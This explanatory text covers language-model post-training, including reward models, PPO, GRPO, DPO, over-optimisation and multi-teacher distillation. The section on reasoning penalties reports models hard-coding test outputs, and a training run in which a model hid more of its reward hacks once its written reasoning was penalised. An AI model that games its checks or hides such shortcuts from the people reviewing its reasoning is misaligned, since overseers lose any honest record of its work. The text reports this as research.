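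*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work showing that such disagreement, which researchers long treated as error, can also come from ambiguous text or from real differences in values, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Individuals are also inconsistent in their own judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements of potentially harmful content varied within a single theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied gradually across the whole group, with no distinct set of bad labelers to remove.

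A single score can't separate error from a difference in values. Suppose 60 percent of labelers choose a short answer and 40 percent a detailed one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the short one. The gap is the same whether everyone prefers short answers and some labelers chose carelessly, or 40 percent of users want detail. Training towards short answers serves everyone in the first case but works against those 40 percent in the second. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, describes a related problem: once developers merge the labels into one verdict per comparison, a model is rewarded as much for taking a decisive side where people are split as where they agree.

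One remedy is to keep each person's labels and train several reward models, one for each group of people with similar preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that small groups leave too little data for each model, while large groups hide differences among their members. Developers would also still have to choose which reward model to use when training an assistant for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that adapt to different groups, but they consider it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

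### Replacing the human labeler

Human labels can also teach things that developers don't want. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, guided by about ten written principles called a constitution.

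The researchers began with an assistant that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. It answered harmful requests, criticised its answers under one of the principles and rewrote them. The researchers finetuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, and that model then wrote two answers to each of several harmful requests. Another model answered a multiple-choice question about which answer in each pair better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices, as preference data for harmlessness, with human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning as usual.

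Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older assistants had learned from people who rewarded evasion. People still wrote the principles and labelled the comparisons for helpfulness.

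Bai and colleagues had first checked whether models could judge well enough, using 438 pairs of answers in which the better one was known. Larger models did better, particularly when they reasoned before choosing. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

AI feedback has since become common. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that AI-generated training data became good enough only with GPT-4-class models, and that it made experiments much cheaper and faster. A small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, according to the RLHF Book. Leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and models. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human preference data as high in noise but low in bias, and AI preference data as low in noise but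 high in bias. Collecting more labels helps average out random errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake that a model judge makes every time. Model judges are known to prefer their own writing, for example. People have shared biases too, such as preferring answers that agree with them.

Another approach replaces the overall verdict with a checklist, or rubric, for each request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, used OpenAI models to turn an expert-quality reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had a label such as "Essential" or "Optional", and "Pitfall" marked common mistakes. A model judge can check each item separately, with software adding up the weights, or consider the full list and give one overall score. Rubrics are useful for open-ended questions with no single correct answer, but they can also help when an answer can be checked. A survey,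 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### How accurate reward models are

Reward models are usually tested on whether they give the best of several answers the highest score. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the best models exceeded 95 percent on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. The paper describes the benchmark as too easy and open to bias. RM-Bench is harder, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as testing resistance to differences in style. The best reward model scored 70.1 percent on it overall and 56.1 percent on the hardest part, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

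Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made guessing less rewarding by putting one good answer among three bad ones for most prompts, so that chance is 25 percent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The results varied a lot by subject:

| Judge | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
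| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted to judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, were the hardest category for all three. A small specialised model had the highest average in these mid-2025 tests, although newer general models may well have overtaken it since. The underlying model also mattered. In mathematics, reward models that Malik and colleagues built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones ten times larger built on Llama.

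How well these scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to problems from standard tests. Models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on a Tülu 3 model, and the scores predicted the results much less well. Among reward models that came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts, scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different model than the policy.

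*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason why benchmark accuracy can mislead. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, often from many models, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. Training shifts those answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates.

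## How a model is optimised against the reward

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the policy, the model that writes the answers. The procedure is the same when the score comes from a test or an answer key.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of requests, and the policy writes one or more answers to each. The reward model gives every finished answer a score. Training then compares the score with a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on that request:

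advantage = reward − baseline

The optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −advantage × log p(answer | request)

With an advantage of 1, the loss is essentially the one from instruction finetuning, applied to an answer the policy generated itself. An advantage of 2 doubles the push towards that answer, and a negative advantage makes the answer less likely.

Suppose four answers to one request score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the baseline is their average, 1. Training makes the best answer more probable and the worst less probable, and the two average answers have no effect. Without a baseline, training would also push the policy towards the average answers. Over enough samples, the updates would average out to the same result, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the answers with the strongest push would gain at the expense of the rest, but with a realistic number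 of samples they would be much noisier.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own text, including its mistakes, and distinguishes bad alternatives from good ones. But a single score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 token choices. Well-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as the systems that play Go and StarCraft, involved 250 to 3,000 moves.

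RLHF also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, usually token by token:

penalty for a token = β × [log p_policy(token) − log p_reference(token)]

Developers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 2.08, and a β of 0.04 reduces the reward by 0.083. Summing these differences over each answer and averaging the sums over many answers gives the KL divergence between the two models. InstructGPT's developers also mixed pretraining updates into this stage to protect the model's other abilities.

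### PPO: a learned baseline and clipped updates

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO's baseline comes from another network, the value model, which learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over one paragraph of a solution, that paragraph probably contained something useful, and its tokens get a positive advantage.

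The value model should help assign credit within an answer, but it needs a lot of memory and compute and is hard to train. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it is typically about as large as the policy. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it difficult to learn accurate predictions for earlier tokens.

PPO also limits how much the policy changes in response to one batch. Because generating answers is slow, developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore keeps track of how each token's probability has changed since then:

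ρ = p_now(token) / p_when written(token)

It maximises the following quantity, averaged over tokens, where A is the advantage and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A common value of ε is 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it and its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.12, so there is no gradient to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, there is no gradient to lower the probability below 0.08. When an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so training can still correct the mistake.

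Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the robot far worse than a random policy. The ranking may not hold for language models, because these networks were tiny and the penalty measured the distance from the previous policy, whereas RLHF measures it from a fixed reference model.

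RLHF generally needs both clipping and a KL penalty because clipping only limits how far the policy moves in each batch. A token whose probability rose 20 percent per batch would go from 0.01 to 0.38 in twenty batches. The KL penalty limits the total change by always comparing the policy with the same frozen model.

### GRPO: a baseline from the policy's other answers

DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the group's average reward is the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

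advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In the example above, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss as a separate term. Lambert explains that dropping the value model saves the memory its weights would occupy and avoids a training problem for which researchers had not established best practices.

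Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large advantage. If one of 64 answers is correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that answer's advantage is 7.9. If half of them are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 1. If all 64 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

DeepSeek's researchers used groups of 64 to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through instruction finetuning. The training set held about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of competition problems. The model's score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, and from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on CMATH, a Chinese test that the training questions did not cover. The researchers made only one update per batch, so the policy had not yet changed when clipping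 would have applied, and clipping had little or no effect.

The rewards in that experiment came from a learned reward model, but GRPO is now also a common choice for RLVR. Some developers who use it with a rule-based check leave out the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training a model to use tools for mathematics. A correct final answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point. Leaving out the penalty also removes the need to run a reference model.

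### The best policy under a KL penalty

The algorithms differ in how they estimate and limit updates, but in RLHF they pursue the same objective. For a request x and an answer y, they look for the policy that maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. For any one request, the best policy has an exact formula, which Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use to analyse what post-training can do. To derive it, write π(y) for the policy's probability of an answer and p_ref(y) for the reference model's, and leave out x for brevity. The objective is then a sum over all possible answers:

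Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / p_ref(y) ) ]

Next, define a distribution p\* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a number Z that makes the results add up to 1:

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log( p\*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z

If this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave:

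β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p\*)

The policy has no influence on Z. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum when π equals p\*, or in the usual notation:

p\*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

For example, suppose a request has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
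|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

For β = 1, the calculation multiplies the reference probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e³ = 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing them by their sum, 2.38, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers. The average reward is 0.40 for the reference model, 1.55 for the best policy with β = 1 and 2.75 with β = 0.5. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.68 with β = 1 and 2.37 with β = 0.5. With no penalty, the best policy would always give answer C.

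Li and Liu express the same result as a rule for any two answers a and b:

log( p\*(a) / p\*(b) ) = log( p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

In the example, the reference model gives A fourteen times the probability of C, and log 14 is 2.64. C's reward is 3 higher than A's, so C overtakes A once 3/β exceeds 2.64, which happens when β falls below 1.14. Li and Liu note that behaviour can seem to change suddenly, because a small change in β or the rewards can shift most of the probability to an answer that used to be uncommon.

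An answer with the same reward of 3 but a starting probability of one in a billion ends at about 8 in a billion with β = 1 and 18 in a billion with β = 0.5. It remains very unlikely in both cases, which is partly why post-training depends on what the base model can already do.

In practice, β is often much smaller. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, at which a reward higher by 1 would multiply an answer's relative probability by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. That figure is a rough guide because GRPO rescales the rewards, but the optimum is clearly very far from the reference model. Training runs typically end long before they reach it, and they can reinforce only the answers that the policy samples, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than where a particular run will stop.

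### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, interpret the formula as a case of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by a factor for how well the belief fits the evidence, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the factor for the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In the example with β = 1, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 14, and the reward multiplies them by 20 to give 20 to 14.

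The Bradley-Terry model relates this factor to labelers' preferences. If labelers prefer one answer to another 73 percent of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the two scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other by 2.7. With β = 0.5, it multiplies by 2.7 twice, as though a second, independent piece of evidence favored the same answer. With β = 0.04, it applies the same odds 25 times.

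Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the KL penalty is more than a technical fix. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever answer scores highest, and the model no longer represents the range of reasonable ways to respond. Adding the penalty gives the policy a well-defined target distribution, which reinforcement learning is one of several ways to approximate. Another is to sample many answers from the reference model and favour those with high rewards.

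The analogy assumes that the reward is good evidence of which answers people want. If the reward model overrates an answer, a small β amplifies that error too.

### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same equation to avoid reinforcement learning. Solved for the reward, it says that any policy is the best policy for some reward:

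r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

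loss = −log sigmoid( β log[ π(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ] )

The policy's own probabilities now replace the reward model's scores. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the chosen answer is 50 percent. For that prediction to reach 73 percent with β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must be about 22,000 times higher under the policy than under the reference model. If both answers have 200 tokens, the policy can reach this by raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer by only about 2.5 percent and lowering each one in the rejected answer by the same proportion.

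DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. It needs no separate reward model or value model, the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, and developers can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. The process is close to ordinary finetuning, with two answers per request instead of one.

The disadvantage is that the comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes. Other models may have written the answers, and even if the policy wrote them, it soon writes different ones. If it develops a new fault, the dataset may contain no comparison that penalises it. A separate reward model can score the policy's latest answers, although it becomes less reliable as they become less like its training data.

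The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Training can reduce the loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In one experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others reduced its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

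The lack of fresh answers hurts performance more on some tasks and datasets than on others. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on the same preference data and found that PPO did better by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general tasks. Better preference data improved some results by up to 8 points, so a developer with limited time might gain more from improving the data than from switching to PPO. Developers can also run DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and training continues on those comparisons. This restores much of the benefit of fresh answers but also brings back the work of generating and judging them.

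### Over-optimisation

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Early in training, answers with higher scores are usually better, but as training continues, more of the increase in the score comes from the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model being trained exploits a particular flaw.

When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summarisation model lightly against the reward model, labelers preferred its summaries to those of the starting model. As they optimised much harder, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less.

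Tracing this pattern across different reward models and amounts of training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

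They used two kinds of optimisation. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting value:

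best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a describes how much optimisation helps at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons produced higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

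Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of over-optimisation, depending on the method.

The experiments also cast doubt on a common justification for the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, adding the penalty to PPO raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. In these runs, the penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping training earlier would, but didn't steer it towards changes that were really better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The penalty can still be useful, because a developer who can't see the true score needs some way to avoid optimising too far against the proxy.

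The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the curves show only how the proxies' errors grow relative to it. They don't show any mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxies. The earlier result with human judges suggests that the general shape is real, but there is no reason to expect the peak at the same point.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that as the policy moved away from the reference model, DPO and two similar methods got worse in much the same way as methods that use a reward model. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data.

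Developers can push the peak further out by updating the reward model as the policy changes. DeepSeekMath describes a version of GRPO that does this in rounds. In each round, the researchers use the policy's latest answers to build new training data for the reward model, mix in 10 percent of the older data and continue training it. They also replace the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change. In the example with three answers, two rounds with β = 1 and unchanged rewards lead to the same optimum as one round with β = 0.5, where answer C has a probability of 0.89.

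### Longer answers

The best-known symptom of over-optimisation is excessive length. A reward model trained on labelers' preference for longer answers can learn to reward length itself, and writing more is one of the easiest changes for a policy to learn. Training can exaggerate agreement with the user in the same way.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based only on answer length, to test how much of RLHF's benefit length could explain. Training on this reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over finetuned models. Another language model judged the comparisons, and such judges also tend to favour long answers, so the result shows a weakness in the evaluation as much as in the training.

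One response is to correct for length when comparing models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a statistical model to a judge's choices and uses it to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the benchmark's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking based on user votes, up from 0.94.

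Length bias can also come from the training algorithm, even when the reward is a simple check of the final answer. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens within each answer, which, as in instruction finetuning, gives each token of a long answer less weight. This discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this averaging, along with the division by the standard deviation, and wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. These results suggest that the averaging caused some of the growth in length during reinforcement learning, which had often looked like a sign that a model was learning to reason more deeply.

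### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

Automatic checks can also have loopholes. A coding model may write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks substantially increases how often models exploit these loopholes. Developers can penalise shortcuts, but what the model learns from the penalty depends on how the shortcuts are detected.

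Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this went wrong in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, which would suggest that the penalty had worked if judged by wording alone.

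In the solutions, however, features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

The formula for the best policy shows why this could happen. A penalty on reasoning that mentions a shortcut lowers the reward for taking the shortcut openly but not for taking it silently. Giving up the shortcut also avoids the penalty, but it loses the reward that the shortcut earns. In Google's run, the odds of a hack being silent rose by a factor of about 4.5. In the formula, a penalty of only 1.5β on openly discussed shortcuts would produce an increase of that size.

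In a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to detect when a model is exploiting a flawed reward, and in the run where it was penalised, it became less informative while the exploitation grew.

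## How current models combine the stages

Developers usually train a model with several of these methods, because each covers something the others don't. The order and balance of the methods have changed a lot since 2022. According to Lambert, they changed more in the past year than in the previous three.

### From three steps to many rounds

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with instruction finetuning, then reward modelling, then PPO. The PPO step used 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no labels. Each step relied on the one before it. Finetuned models wrote most of the answers that labelers ranked, and both the reward model and the policy started from finetuned weights.

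Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could repeat the last two steps, with labelers comparing answers from the newest policy, but they did little of this themselves. By 2024, developers were using repeated rounds to train leading open models such as Meta's Llama 3. In a typical round, as Lambert describes it, the current model writes new answers, a reward model or model judge scores them, and DPO, PPO or rejection sampling updates the model. Rejection sampling means generating several answers to each request and finetuning on the best. The fresh answers in each round help limit over-optimisation.

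The 2024 recipes also added stages. Tülu 3 used instruction finetuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts Tülu 3's preference data at about a million comparisons, up from about 100,000 for InstructGPT. The RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts, so RLVR was still a small addition to a recipe based on imitation and preferences.

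### DeepSeek-R1 and the growth of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main part of the process in January 2025. Its researchers first trained R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on a base model, with no instruction finetuning. They used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning behaviour of the full model, R1, which went through four stages:

1. finetuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning
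2. reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks
3. finetuning on answers chosen by rejection sampling
4. a final round of reinforcement learning

Finetuning has a different purpose here than in InstructGPT. Starting with examples of reasoning probably leaves fewer questions that the model always fails, and the model learns nothing from such questions under GRPO. The second round of finetuning uses the model's successful answers from reinforcement learning as ordinary training examples, which developers can mix with examples of other tasks.

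Results that OpenAI published with its o1 model in September 2024 created the incentive to expand reinforcement learning. Each doubling of the compute used for reinforcement learning raised accuracy on competition mathematics by roughly the same amount. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones, but the gains were large enough to justify much longer runs.

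Lambert contrasts RLHF, where the reward is a learned proxy and the main difficulty is over-optimisation, with RLVR, where the reward is exact and the main difficulty is getting the skill to carry over to other tasks. "Exact" is slightly too strong, though. When NVIDIA trained a model to fix bugs in real software, the model could in principle find the official fix in the project's later history. NVIDIA therefore deleted that history from the model's copy of each project and blocked commands that could download it again (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

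### Olmo 3, open at every stage

Many developers release a finished model without its training data, and some don't release the base model either. Qwen3 32B, for example, has no public base model, so outsiders can't measure what its post-training changed. Olmo 3 is useful for research because the Allen Institute published the data and intermediate models from every stage of training.

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, goes through pretraining and midtraining, then instruction finetuning and DPO, and finally RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues built new datasets for every stage. They report that the 32-billion-parameter version came close to Qwen3 32B on reasoning tests after training on a sixth as many tokens.

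They also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained, like R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Because the base model's training data is public, researchers can check whether a behaviour that appears during reinforcement learning was already common in that data.

Reinforcement learning for a later version, Olmo 3.1, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, according to Lambert, or some 150,000 GPU-hours. Instruction finetuning for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 192 GPU-hours. The Olmo model is four times larger, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The Olmo model's scores were still rising when the developers had to stop training.

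### Many specialists, one final model

As the number of skills grew, training them all in one run became harder. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. NVIDIA changed its approach to this problem within a few months. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLVR on all tasks at once to prevent such losses, then a separate stage for software engineering, where attempts are slow, and finally RLHF. With the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA found that adding more kinds of task left each with only a few examples per batch, which weakened the training signal for all of them.

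Xiaomi introduced a different arrangement, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo-V2-Flash. Its researchers first finetuned a general model on millions of examples. They then trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, a single student model learned from all the specialists. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the same pattern with more than ten teachers each. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples, and Lambert says the latest GPT models use the method too.

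The teachers don't always share a starting point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) finetuned each specialist separately before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained its software engineering teacher from the base model and its general reasoning teacher from the student.

### What the student is trained on

"On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. Training repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a request from one domain, such as mathematics.
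2. The student writes an answer.
3. The teacher for that domain processes the student's answer and calculates how probable it would have made each token, given everything before it. The teacher writes nothing.
4. Each token gets an advantage, and the student's weights change as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The advantage compares the two models' probabilities:

advantage of a token = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

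Suppose the student has to calculate 15 percent of 80 and writes "0.15 × 80 = 14. Wait". With invented probabilities, four of its tokens might get these advantages:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 |

Training makes the student much less likely to write the wrong result, and more likely to stop and reconsider after writing one. A single reward for the whole answer could not have picked out these tokens.

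The formula is the KL penalty from RLHF with the sign reversed, β set to 1 and the teacher in place of the reference model, so the goal is now to move the student towards the teacher. With no other reward, the best possible student gives the same probabilities as the teacher.

By default, Xiaomi's researchers also add an advantage for the outcome, such as a correct final answer, multiplied by a constant α. By the formula for the best policy, the target then becomes roughly the teacher's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(α × reward). This trains the student to do better than its teacher where the teacher is often wrong.

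Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra were trained using only the probability of the token the student wrote. DeepSeek's researchers found this noisy and often unstable, so they compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA's researchers tried the same in preliminary experiments but saw no improvement, and scores on some agent tests were consistently lower. They suspect that a teacher's full distribution is unreliable after text the teacher would hardly ever write. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that uses the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the rest. No experiment has compared these versions on the same model and teachers at full scale, so the disagreement may reflect differences in the rest of the training.

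### How much of the teachers' skill carries over

The student often matches its teachers, but not on everything:

| Model | Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
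| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

Xiaomi's method reduced the see-saw effect but did not eliminate it. MiMo-V2-Flash equalled or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, but it closed less than a third of the gap on BrowseComp. On creative writing, where no specialist was better than the student, its score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These results don't support Xiaomi's claim in the abstract that the method lets the student "perfectly master teacher expertise".

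NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the results were weak because the teacher can only judge what the student writes. The student can learn the teacher's better choices in situations it already reaches. But Nemotron's general reasoning teacher had trained on about 40 billion additional tokens, mostly written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If that teacher solves a problem by a route the student almost never attempts, scoring the student's attempts provides little information about that route. The BrowseComp result for MiMo-V2-Flash fits this explanation, because that teacher was the only one in Xiaomi's comparison whose lead came from finetuning instead of reinforcement learning.

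NVIDIA's researchers briefly finetuned the student on the teachers' kind of data before distillation to bring it closer to them. This warm-up raised the final BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4 but made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers don't give scores for the warm-up alone, so some of the gain may have come directly from finetuning.

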